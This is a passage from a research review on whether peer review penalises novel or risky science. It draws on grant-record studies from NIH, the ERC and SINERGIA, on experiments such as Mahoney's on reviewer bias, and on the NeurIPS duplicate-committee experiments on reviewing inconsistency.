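The same competition provides the best-known evidence of a novelty penalty, a lower score for novel work than for less novel work of equal merit. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell steeply among the most novel fifth of proposals. Overall, the estimated difference between the least and the most novel proposal was 2.7 points.

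This estimate is much less secure than the one for distance. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, but they couldn't randomize the novelty of the proposals themselves. Novel proposals may have come from weaker researchers or concerned less promising topics, so they adjusted for the author's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as length and number of references. They had this information only for proposals from inside the university, which left 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, or only around 50 proposals at about fourteen evaluators each.

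The result depends on these adjustments. Without them, the estimated penalty is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding more measures of the author's record barely changed the adjusted estimate, so they probably haven't missed anything important. But the size of the penalty is still uncertain. In an earlier working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), they used all 2,130 pairs and fewer adjustments, and found that one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, or about 7 places out of 150. The 2016 estimate implies a drop of about 0.8 points, three times as much.

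They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average. They cite Lee Fleming's research on patents, which found that new combinations of components succeed less often than familiar ones but produce more of the breakthroughs. If the same is true of research proposals, reviewers who mark down novelty are right about the average project, but a funder who wants breakthroughs should still sometimes overrule them.

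The argument that evaluators misread novel proposals rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Evaluators had also rated each proposal's feasibility, and in the working paper these ratings accounted for only 23% of the penalty, so most of it didn't come from a belief that novel projects would be harder to carry out. Rivalry seemed unlikely too, because evaluators close to a proposal penalised its novelty about as much as distant ones did. But that comparison is so imprecise that a difference of two points in one direction, or one and a half in the other, would also fit the data. Finally, evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores with the usual amount of disagreement. One might expect more disagreement if they could see that novel ideas might turn out either very well or very badly, and Boudreau and colleagues suspect that evaluators can't perceive the upside at all.

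A funder can also learn little from the experiment about decades-old unorthodox agendas, because their keywords would already have appeared together many times.

### Weaknesses count for more than strengths

Reviewers who give more weight to what might go wrong than to what might go right can be hard on unusual work without misreading or disliking it. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to imagine hearing a colleague summarise a proposal. Each reviewer read one summary of an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses and a second that described a moderate risk in the research plan, the lead researcher's experience, or both. Every version conveyed the same strengths in the project's importance, innovation and research environment.

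The risky proposal got a worse overall score from 65% of reviewers when the risk concerned the researcher, 79% when it concerned the plan and 88% when it concerned both. Reviewers also gave lower ratings to aspects that hadn't changed. They rated the research environment lower in the risky versions, and the researcher lower when only the plan was risky. When a risk was present, their ratings of importance and innovation had less influence on the overall score. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, which used the same kind of summaries, also found lower ratings for unchanged aspects. When its reviewers scored the proposals again two weeks later, their ratings of the researcher or the plan were more consistent if the summary had described a weakness there, perhaps because weaknesses are easier to remember.

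Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks dominate strengths, but their design can't fully establish this. They varied only the risks, so their results don't show how far a more important idea would have made up for a risky plan. The summaries also described the risk more specifically than the benefit. In one, the risk was that the later stages couldn't go ahead if a treatment proved toxic in the first, while the benefit was only "high potential for translational impact". It is sensible for a reviewer to give more weight to the more specific statement. Real proposals may well have the same imbalance, since it is easier to describe how an experiment could fail than what would follow if an unfamiliar idea were right.

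*Risk evaluation in peer review of grant applications* (Gallo, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey in which 81% of reviewers said they considered innovation when choosing the best science, and 58% said the risks of innovative research affected their scores. The 58% doesn't show that reviewers were too cautious, because they should give risk some weight.

Talking to other reviewers may make the imbalance worse. Lane and co-authors (2022) ran two experiments on real submissions for research awards, in which reviewers scored proposals independently and then saw other people's scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) cites this work as evidence that seeking consensus increases the influence of negative scores. This matters for contested proposals. Suppose half a panel gives a proposal 8 out of 10 and the other half gives it 4. If, after seeing each other's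 scores, the enthusiasts lower theirs by two points and the critics raise theirs by one, the average falls from 6 to 5.5. A proposal that everyone had scored 6 would stay at 6, because no reviewer would see a lower score.

This greater weight on negative information would magnify the effects of all three mechanisms, though it isn't a bias against heterodoxy as such. An extra flaw that an expert spots, a misunderstanding, or an objection from a rival school can hurt a proposal more than an equally strong point in its favour can help it.

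### Disagreement that an average hides

Most funders rank proposals by the average of the reviewers' scores, so a proposal that everyone finds decent can rank the same as one that half the panel loves and half dislikes. To find out whether scientists would do the same, Carson and colleagues asked 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants to rank projects in the order they would fund them. Each researcher saw four sets of four projects. Every project had a real title and abstract but invented scores from thirty reviewers, shown with their average and a measure of their spread.

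They cared most about a project's average score, but they also preferred projects with more disagreement among their scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average raised a project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, while the same increase in the variance raised it by 1.8 points. On the nine-point scale (reversed here so that higher is better), they would give up about 0.1 points of average score for one extra unit of variance.

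A funder could copy this preference by ranking proposals on the average plus a tenth of the variance. Take three proposals with ten reviewers each:

| Reviewers' scores | Average | Variance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Five give 9, five give 3 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| One gives 9, nine give 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The proposal that divides reviewers moves ahead of the one that everybody finds decent, but the proposal with a single champion stays far behind. A rule like this would therefore help an agenda that splits the field but not one that almost everybody rejects. After accounting for variance, the scientists showed no detectable preference for proposals that split reviewers into two camps.

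Scientists whose own research was closer to a project liked disagreement among reviewers more, while those one standard deviation further away than average were almost indifferent to it. Experts close to a proposal's subject, who scored harshly in Boudreau's experiment, may therefore be the most willing to fund a project despite harsh scores from others. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned that a budget cut let them keep only three. They tended to drop a project with more varied scores than those they kept. When the budget grew instead, they showed no particular preference for varied scores in the project they added.

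Applying the whole group's preferences to scores from this and earlier studies would change about 4% to 6% of funding decisions, and applying the closer experts' preferences would change about 10%. It is unknown whether these changes would be improvements. Carson and colleagues couldn't check whether projects that had divided their reviewers did better, because NIH doesn't give researchers access to individual reviewers' scores. Disagreement also isn't a reliable sign of an original idea. Gallo and Schmaling found that scores varied more for riskier proposals, but Boudreau and colleagues found no extra variation for novel ones. A bonus for variance might mostly reward plans with a flaw that only some reviewers take seriously. It would also be erratic in small panels, since three scores give a poor estimate of how much a larger group would disagree.

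The choices made by the scientists in Carson's study had no real consequences, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. Gallo and Schmaling's response rates were even lower. *The present and future of peer review* warns that experimental conditions can differ from normal ones when reviewers know they are in an experiment. People who volunteer for a study of peer review may be unusually tolerant of disagreement, or may want to appear so.

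### The same study with an unwelcome conclusion

Experimenters can test whether reviewers defend their own views by keeping a study's methods fixed and changing only its topic or its findings. Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow (2000) changed the topic. They wrote a short, methodologically sound report of a fictitious trial of an obesity treatment, and covertly tested how journal reviewers judged it. Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that the report had two versions, identical except that one treatment was conventional and the other unconventional. Times Higher Education wrote that the results seemed "at first reading" to support the complaint that journals won't publish good research on alternative medicine.

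Saul Green objected, in *Biased Reviewers?*, that Ernst had not considered whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically plausible. This is a serious objection, because base rates matter when judging results as well as proposals. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of a false alarm for one that doesn't. If half of all conventional treatments work, a positive result makes it 94% likely that this one does. If only 2% of unconventional treatments work, the same result makes it only 25% likely. A reviewer would then be right to trust the report on the unconventional treatment less, provided the 2% estimate was well founded. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers treated unorthodox work differently, but not whether they were defending orthodoxy or using what they knew.

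*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) comes closer to separating these. Mahoney sent a manuscript to 75 reviewers from a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and 67 replied with reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding young children for doing puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism claimed this happens, and behaviourists mostly denied it. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results in which rewarded children stayed more interested. For another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph so that the rewarded children appeared less interested. A third group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that favoured behaviourism in one group and its critics in the other.

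| Version | Methods (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Results suit the reviewer's school | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Results contradict it | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Reviewers judged identical methods to be much better when they liked the results. One who saw welcome results called the manuscript "a very fine study", while one who saw the opposite wrote that it had so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin. Reviewers' final recommendations were no more favorable for manuscripts with welcome results than for those with no results, so the difference came from marking down unwelcome ones. Manuscripts with ambiguous results fared worst, however the discussion section interpreted them. That is discouraging for a new agenda, whose early results may well be ambiguous.

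A behaviourist with good reason to think that rewards are harmless could justify some of this suspicion. The reviewers' uneven detection of a typing error is harder to defend. Both versions of the manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children equally into three groups, which is impossible. Of the 14 reviewers who saw unwelcome results, 10 noticed the mistake, compared with only 3 of the 12 who saw welcome results. If reviewers check only the results they dislike, they will miss errors in work that supports their own views.

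This is the strongest evidence in any of these experiments that reviewers defend their own view, but it comes from 26 people. The reviewers also agreed poorly with each other. Their agreement was 0.30 on the final recommendation (1 would be perfect), although they had predicted 0.72, and 0.03 on the quality of the methods. Conferences have since tested agreement on a much larger scale by having two sets of reviewers judge the same papers.

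A larger experiment also found selective checking, this time depending on whether a treatment appeared to work. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess a trial report that found either a benefit or no difference. The reviewers detected more errors in the version that found no difference, scored its methods lower and were less likely to recommend it. They may have had no school of thought to protect, so some of the extra scrutiny that Mahoney saw could be a reaction to any disappointing or surprising result. Mahoney could have tested this by also sending both versions of his manuscript to critics of behaviourism. If reviewers defend their own view, the critics should have preferred the version that the behaviourists marked down, and found the error more often in the version that the behaviourists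 favoured.

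## What grant records show about novelty and risk

The experiments on reviewers mostly involved small prizes or invented manuscripts. Grant records cover decades of decisions with careers and large sums at stake, but nobody assigned the proposals at random, and researchers can rarely see the rejected ones. Studies of these records seem to contradict each other. In the largest study, American scientists whose projects were more novel were more likely to win renewals of their grants. In two European programmes, scientists with a record of novel work were less likely to win a grant in the first place.

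### Four kinds of risk at NIH

The standard NIH grant for a scientist with their own laboratory is the R01. It runs for a few years, after which the holder can compete for a renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 of these grant periods between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which led to a renewal. They couldn't read the renewal applications, so they inferred how risky each project was from the papers it had already produced. They used four measures:

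- Extreme outcomes: the gap in citation rank between the project's most and least cited papers.
- Disruption: how far later research cites the project's most disruptive paper without also citing the older work it built on.
- Pivoting: the share of keyword pairs in the project's papers that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
- Standing out: the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same NIH institute, review committee and year.

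Riskier projects were renewed less often on all four measures. The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for the scientist's age, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution, year and committee.

| Measure | Safest tenth against the middle | Riskiest tenth against the middle | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
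| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

More than half of each gap comes from a bonus for the safest projects, so even if NIH stopped penalizing its riskiest grantees, scientists would still have a good reason to be very cautious.

These measures may not capture risk well. If two grants' best papers both rank in the 95th percentile for citations, but the first grant's weakest paper is in the 60th percentile and the second's is in the 5th, the second grant counts as riskier. Yet a committee that preferred the first may only have noticed the second's poor paper. Adjusting for the number of papers and the quality of the journals shrank some of the gaps but didn't remove them. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, also cautioned that nobody had validated the measures against outside data, and that the records don't distinguish scientists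 who failed to win a renewal from those who never applied for one. The second problem matters most for pivoting, because a scientist who has moved to a new subject may not want to renew a grant for the old one.

Azoulay and Greenblatt reply that most grantees probably do apply for renewal. If many let their grants lapse, the share of grants renewed would be well below the success rate of renewal applications. In 2015 the share renewed was 35.9% and the success rate was 34.5%. They also found a similar penalty for pivoting when the original proposal had announced the pivot, which means the committee had approved it in advance.

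### Novelty had the opposite effect

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately from risk, as the share of a project's keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. More novel projects were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as riskier projects were less likely to be. Accounting for novelty barely changed the penalty for risk.

Two cases from medicine illustrate the difference between novelty and risk. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which doctors had long blamed on stress and acid. The idea was novel and unpopular but straightforward to test. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Judah Folkman's work on how tumours recruit blood vessels was technically difficult as well as unpopular. Few scientists built on it for more than a decade,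 by which time follow-up work might no longer have counted as novel.

None of the measures shows whether influential people in a field think an agenda is mistaken. Standing out comes closest, but a project can combine unusual topics without anyone disliking it. Standing out also has the smallest gap, at 4 points.

### Is the penalty too small or too large?

Every project in these records had already won one grant, so the records probably understate the penalty for risk. Suppose a panel receives 100 cautious and 100 risky proposals of equal merit. It funds 20 of the cautious ones and 12 of the risky ones, and later renews 10 and 5 of them. The renewal rates are 50% and 42%, a modest gap, but a cautious proposal is twice as likely as a risky one to win both grants. If risky projects had to be better to win the first grant, the renewal gap would be even narrower. The records also leave out grants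 that produced no papers and ideas that scientists never submitted. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound. They are probably right, but grants that scientists chose not to renew could make the gap look bigger than it is.

A penalty for risk could still be sensible, since scientists may be overconfident about their own projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that this one is excessive, partly because funders should be most tolerant of risk where they know least and have the most to learn. Yet the penalty tended to be larger for new investigators and more novel research, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. The evidence on novel research is mixed, because the penalty clearly grew with novelty on only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out. A committee could also defend being stricter with newcomers, because it knows less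 about them, so one failed project counts for more than it would for a scientist with thirty years of successes.

Their other reason is a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed for discrimination. If a committee holds risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects it approves should do better than the safe ones it approves. Among renewed grants, riskier projects did produce papers with more patent citations, but for extreme outcomes this pattern reversed after adjusting for the project's earlier productivity.

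The test can mislead when one group varies more than the other. Suppose safe and risky projects both have an average value of zero, but safe ones have a standard deviation of 1 and risky ones 2. A committee that can see each project's value and funds everything above 1 applies the same bar to both groups. Yet the safe projects it funds will have an average value of 1.5, and the risky ones 2.3. Risky projects vary more almost by definition, so the success of funded ones in patents is weak evidence that they faced a higher bar.

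### Novel applicants in Europe

The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 with a mission to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research, and in its early years funded about one application in ten. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) analysed about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. About 14% of applicants had published at least one highly novel paper in the previous five years, meaning one in the top 1% of its field for citing journals that no earlier paper had cited together.

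These applicants won grants about as often as everyone else. But applicants who publish a lot are more likely to have at least one highly novel paper, and also more likely to win. Compared with applicants who had similar publication records, the novel ones did worse. If an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a highly cited paper has a 10% chance of a grant, the estimates imply these chances for the others:

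| | No highly novel paper | A highly novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| No highly cited paper | 10% | 7% |
| A highly cited paper | 20% | 15% |

Having a highly cited paper therefore raised an applicant's chances much more than having a novel one lowered them, but the penalty for novelty remained. Veugelers and colleagues had expected most of the harm to occur in the first round, when each panel sorts through 100 to 200 short proposals and probably relies on applicants' citations and journals. Novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to attract citations. But the penalty was about the same in the second round, when panels read full proposals with help from outside experts.

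Early-career scientists who were rejected in the second round went on to publish less highly novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret this as the scientists learning from the rejection. If they are right, a field loses more than the rejected project, because rejection also changes what scientists attempt next.

The 2022 version uses novelty as a stand-in for risk, on the grounds that highly novel papers are unusually likely to be either highly cited or hardly cited at all. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), refers to novelty instead. That wording is safer because novelty and risk had opposite effects at NIH.

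*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021), a smaller Swiss study, found a larger penalty for novelty. It examined all 255 applications between 2008 and 2012 to SINERGIA, a programme meant to promote breakthroughs by teams. It classed scientists as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper that was the first to cite a particular pair of journals together, and at least twenty later papers had cited the same pair. The second condition screens out combinations that led nowhere. Some of the people reviewers marked down therefore had ideas that others soon found useful, though the reviewers often couldn't have known about the later papers.

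Teams with a novel leader scored 0.7 points lower on a six-point scale, and after adjustments their chance of winning a grant was 31 percentage points lower. The estimate is based on only about 35 such teams. Roughly ten of them (29%) won a grant, compared with 47% of other teams. Teams with just a few novel members faced no clear penalty.

Novel scientists were nonetheless more likely to apply. They made up 17% of applicants but only 5% of eligible scientists who didn't apply. Much of this difference arose because applicants were more senior and published more, but novel scientists were still about 15% more likely to apply after adjustments. This is some evidence against the penalty deterring them from applying. It doesn't show what they proposed, though, and a scientist with a novel record could have submitted their safest idea.

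### NIH prefers ideas that have had time to mature

*NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2020) examined published papers instead of grant applications. It dated the newest idea in each of 992,633 American biomedical papers from 2010 to 2016 by finding when the idea's name first appeared in the literature. NIH had supported more than 60% of the papers whose newest idea was 10 to 25 years old, but only about 50% of those whose newest idea was either very recent or long established.

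NIH's apparent preference for newer ideas could arise because it spends heavily on fast-moving areas such as genomics, where most ideas are fairly new. When Packalen and Bhattacharya compared papers on the same kind of idea in the same research area, most of the advantage for newer ideas disappeared, and NIH support for work on the most recent ones was well below average. In the 1990s, papers on very recent ideas had not yet fallen behind papers on old ones, so NIH's support seems to have become more conservative.

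Some of the delay may be unavoidable. A scientist has to write a proposal, wait for a decision, do the work and publish it, so a paper on a two-year-old idea is unlikely to come from a grant that proposed to study it. Packalen and Bhattacharya acknowledge that the results also depend on what scientists chose to propose. Still, the results suggest that a funder can support plenty of new science by choosing the right fields while neglecting the newest work within each.

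### How the studies could all be right

These penalties are in the units of the earlier half-point example, where one point is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores. The ERC's penalty for a highly novel paper is about 0.2, and the gap at NIH between the safest and riskiest tenths is 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the measure. Both are below half a point. The small Swiss study found a larger penalty, about 0.5 before adjustments and 0.9 after them.

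NIH's apparent reward for novelty may partly reflect differences in how the studies define novelty. Veugelers and colleagues singled out papers in the top 1% for novelty, while Azoulay and Greenblatt measured it across its whole range. In a randomised trial, Boudreau and colleagues found that scores rose with moderate novelty and fell only for the most novel proposals, so reviewers could reward novelty in general and still penalise it at the extreme. Another possible explanation is that keyword pairs new to PubMed may also be fashionable, for example because they involve a recently discovered gene that many laboratories want to study. But Azoulay and Greenblatt's results held up when they counted only pairs less than a year old, which leaves little time for a fashion to develop.

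They also measured the novelty of a project, whereas the European and Swiss studies measured the novelty of a person. Only 40% of the papers that NIH scientists published during a grant period acknowledged that grant. A scientist might pursue conventional work with one grant and unusual work with another, or with no grant at all.

The timing of the decision may matter most. A renewal committee judges a project partly on what it has produced, and in Gross and Bergstrom's model, judging research after it is done favours work that reviewers disagreed with beforehand. Novel projects could therefore struggle to win a first grant and still do well at renewal. Risky projects would not benefit in the same way, because the committee can also see which ones failed. If this explanation is right, a new agenda most needs help with its first grant, while a risky one needs a funder who will renew after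 a failure. Nobody has tested this by following the same proposals through both decisions.

### Whether panel scores predict results

If panels can tell which projects will succeed, a poor score for an unusual proposal is a good reason to reject it. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tested this on 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each proposal a percentile score, its rank among those the same committee reviewed that year, with 0 the best. Grants with scores ten points worse produced 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after adjustments for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so reviewers learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

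Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant had above-average citations and another had below-average citations, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% received no citations.

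Both results are correct. Fang and colleagues' figures imply that a grant with a score ten points better receives about 96 more citations on average. That is a third of the 291-citation average for all grants, but small compared with the standard deviation of 574. A funder choosing a thousand grants will do noticeably better by following the scores, because luck averages out, but someone deciding whether to fund a single agenda learns very little from a ten-point difference.

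Scores are also least informative where the decisions are hardest. Li and Agha found that a grant scored near 0 produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% for citations than one scored near 10. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. They think NIH is unlikely to be rejecting many high-potential proposals, because among funded grants, better scores went with more highly cited papers. But they had to extrapolate from funded proposals to rejected ones. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) reports that 97% of funded applications in its sample scored 30 or better, so there are few results from applications with worse scores. A panel could also rank proposals well overall and still mark down every risky one slightly.

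Grants funded despite poor scores offer some evidence about the kinds of proposals that usually go unfunded. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample scored worse than 50, and NIH staff presumably chose deliberately to fund them. These grants did better than their scores suggested, and among them, worse scores were associated with more citations. Staff may have recognised something that the committees missed, but because they selected these proposals individually, the result doesn't show that a typical proposal with such a score deserved funding. Less extreme exceptions are common. Fang and colleagues cite a government audit in which 13% of the R01 applications that NIH funded from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the usual cutoff.

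All of these tests measure success by citations, papers or patents. If a field neglects a correct idea, its members will score the proposal poorly and then not cite the results, so the panel will appear to have predicted well. The scores' modest success in predicting these outcomes is therefore better evidence that panels can judge work within an accepted framework than that they can judge the framework itself.

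### Reviewers who favour their own area

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed about work close to their own and more favourable to it. In the randomised trial, by contrast, the experts closest to a proposal's topic gave the lowest scores.

Experts might well notice more flaws in work close to their own and also want their area to prosper, so their scores would depend on which tendency is stronger. Evaluators in the trial judged anonymous proposals for a small competition, so they had little to gain from promoting their area. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are, since they score the investigator as well as the project, and they help decide how much money their area receives. These differences would explain why the results differ, though neither study tested this explanation.

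An agenda with no supporters on such a committee is at a disadvantage even if nobody there dislikes it, because competing agendas have supporters there who understand their proposals and want them funded. Barring reviewers from judging work close to their own would remove this favouritism, but it would also remove their knowledge of the work. A funder with good records could correct for the favouritism instead. If close reviewers score proposals half a point higher than distant ones do, and those proposals turn out no better, the funder can subtract half a point. Adjusting scores can't make up for what distant reviewers don't know.

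## What happened to papers that reviewers turned down

Grant records seldom show what became of rejected proposals, partly because many of the projects never happen. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, cite an estimate that scientists abandon a third to a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. A paper rejected by a journal, however, describes finished work, and its authors can send it elsewhere. Researchers can then find the published version, count its citations and ask whether the journal made a mistake. As with grants, citations don't reliably identify a correct idea that a whole field ignores.

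### Journals and novelty

Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed review files for 27,323 manuscripts from *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals. They looked at the pairs of journals in each manuscript's reference list and measured how rarely other papers cite those pairs together. The novelty score comes from the most unusual pairs and the conventionality score from the typical pair, so a manuscript can score highly on both.

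The journals accepted 32% of these manuscripts. After adjustments, they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The gap between the most and least conventional fifths was larger, at 19.9 points in favor of the most conventional. Manuscripts that placed a few unusual combinations in an otherwise familiar setting generally did best.

Veugelers and colleagues also looked for unusual pairs of journals, but found that novel applicants to the European Research Council did worse. A general dislike of unfamiliar combinations wouldn't easily explain the difference, because it should hurt manuscripts too. Teplitskiy and colleagues think Gross and Bergstrom's model does explain it, because a manuscript has results that can persuade sceptics, while a grant application has only a plan.

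Most of the preference for novelty came from editors, however. Reviewers' recommendations barely varied with novelty across the journals, so a venue that followed them would have shown little preference for it. Editors were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review, and among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, they accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel (18 points at *Cell*).

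The data are also incomplete, because Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version of each manuscript to measure its novelty and couldn't find one for almost half of those that *Cell* rejected. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If other journals later publish 45 of the rejected ordinary manuscripts but only 35 of the rejected novel ones, the acceptance rate among manuscripts that researchers can find is 31% for ordinary ones and 36% for novel ones. A journal with no preference would then appear to favor novelty almost as much as the study observed. Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that missing papers distort their results much, because novelty also predicted acceptance when they measured it in manuscripts as originally submitted to *Cell*. But *Cell* was the journal where editors liked novelty most, so this check is less reassuring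 about the other journals.

A novel reference list does not make a paper heterodox. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, a fundamental force of physics, as "too removed from reality". The journal objected to the idea, and Fermi could have faced the same objection even if he had cited a very common combination of journals.

### Fourteen rejected papers

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals, which accepted 62. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, other journals published 757 of the rest, and these received fewer citations on average than the 62. Rejected papers that had reached peer review averaged more citations than those that editors had turned down at once. But the 14 most cited papers had all been rejected by the three journals, 12 of them by editors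 who did not consult reviewers.

Some of the journals' success on average may come from publication itself, since a paper in a famous journal gets more readers. Two other studies suggest that this doesn't fully explain it. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes work by Card and DellaVigna on economics journals, where reviewers' scores predicted citations even among rejected papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that, averaged across the rejecting journals, rejected papers received only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

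The 14 rejections are no evidence that the journals were biased against outstanding work. *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* points out that they rejected nearly everything. If each of the top 14 had the same 6.2% chance of acceptance as any other manuscript, there was about a 40% chance that the journals would reject them all.

The rejection of all 14 papers does count against the idea that the journals were good at recognising which papers would matter most. If they had accepted such papers 19% of the time, about three times their usual rate, the chance of rejecting all 14 would have been 5%. A journal's decisions can be right on average and still be poor at predicting which papers will matter most. NIH scores were similarly poor at predicting how individual grants would turn out.

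### Two committees for the same paper

A single rejection may reflect the paper or the luck of who read it. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, separated these by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. They report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021):

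| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate of 23.5%, would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, so a rerun of the conference would have had a very different programme. They agreed mostly on which papers to reject. A paper that one committee turned down had about an 18% chance of being accepted by the other.

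NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with 35% for random decisions. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Growth had not made the process noticeably worse, but making the conference more selective would make it more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary reviews, rather than duplicate committees, to estimate the noise at another leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its simulation with three reviewers per paper reproduces the 2021 figure, so the problem is probably not unique to NeurIPS.

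After correcting for how generously each reviewer scored, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Seven years later, they counted citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could find, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Part of this difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less variation to correlate with citations.

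Randomness in reviewers' decisions can help someone with an unpopular idea, because they need only one acceptance, just as they need only one yes from several independent funders. A paper with a 15% chance of acceptance at each committee has a 48% chance of at least one acceptance in four independent attempts. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if errors are inevitable, inconsistent ones may be better, so that the same type of paper doesn't always suffer from them.

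*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that papers were generally less likely to be accepted when their reviewers disagreed. Among papers with high average scores, the rejected ones had more varied scores, which suggests that a single strong objection could be enough for rejection. Disagreement went with acceptance only among papers with low average scores, presumably because somebody liked the paper enough to argue for it. Carson's biomedical scientists, by contrast, said they preferred contested projects when the average scores were equal.

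### Influential papers that conferences rejected

Machine learning has its own stories of rejected papers. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes a language model trained to predict papers' long-term impact, lists several that ICLR rejected in 2024:

- CogVLM, a model that combines images and text, has 697 citations and later appeared at NeurIPS.
- GPT4RoI, which trains a language model to follow instructions about parts of an image, has 309 and appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision.
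- Language Agent Tree Search, a method for combining a language model's reasoning, acting and planning, has 307 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

None of the three looks unfashionable, since each built on large language models when much of the field was doing the same. The first two had average scores of 5.75 and 5.50, and Jung and colleagues found that ICLR accepted about a third of papers scoring between 5 and 6. These look like borderline papers rejected partly because reviewing is inconsistent. A more striking case is the most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, which has more citations than all but two of the papers accepted that year.

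A list of influential papers that reviewers rejected can't give an error rate, however long it is, because nobody compiled it from a known number of influential papers. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 100 of which will become influential, and accepts a quarter of all submissions. If reviewers can't recognise the influential papers at all, the conference will reject about 75 of them. If reviewers recognise enough of them to accept 60, it will still reject 40, so someone looking for a few embarrassing rejections would find them in either case.

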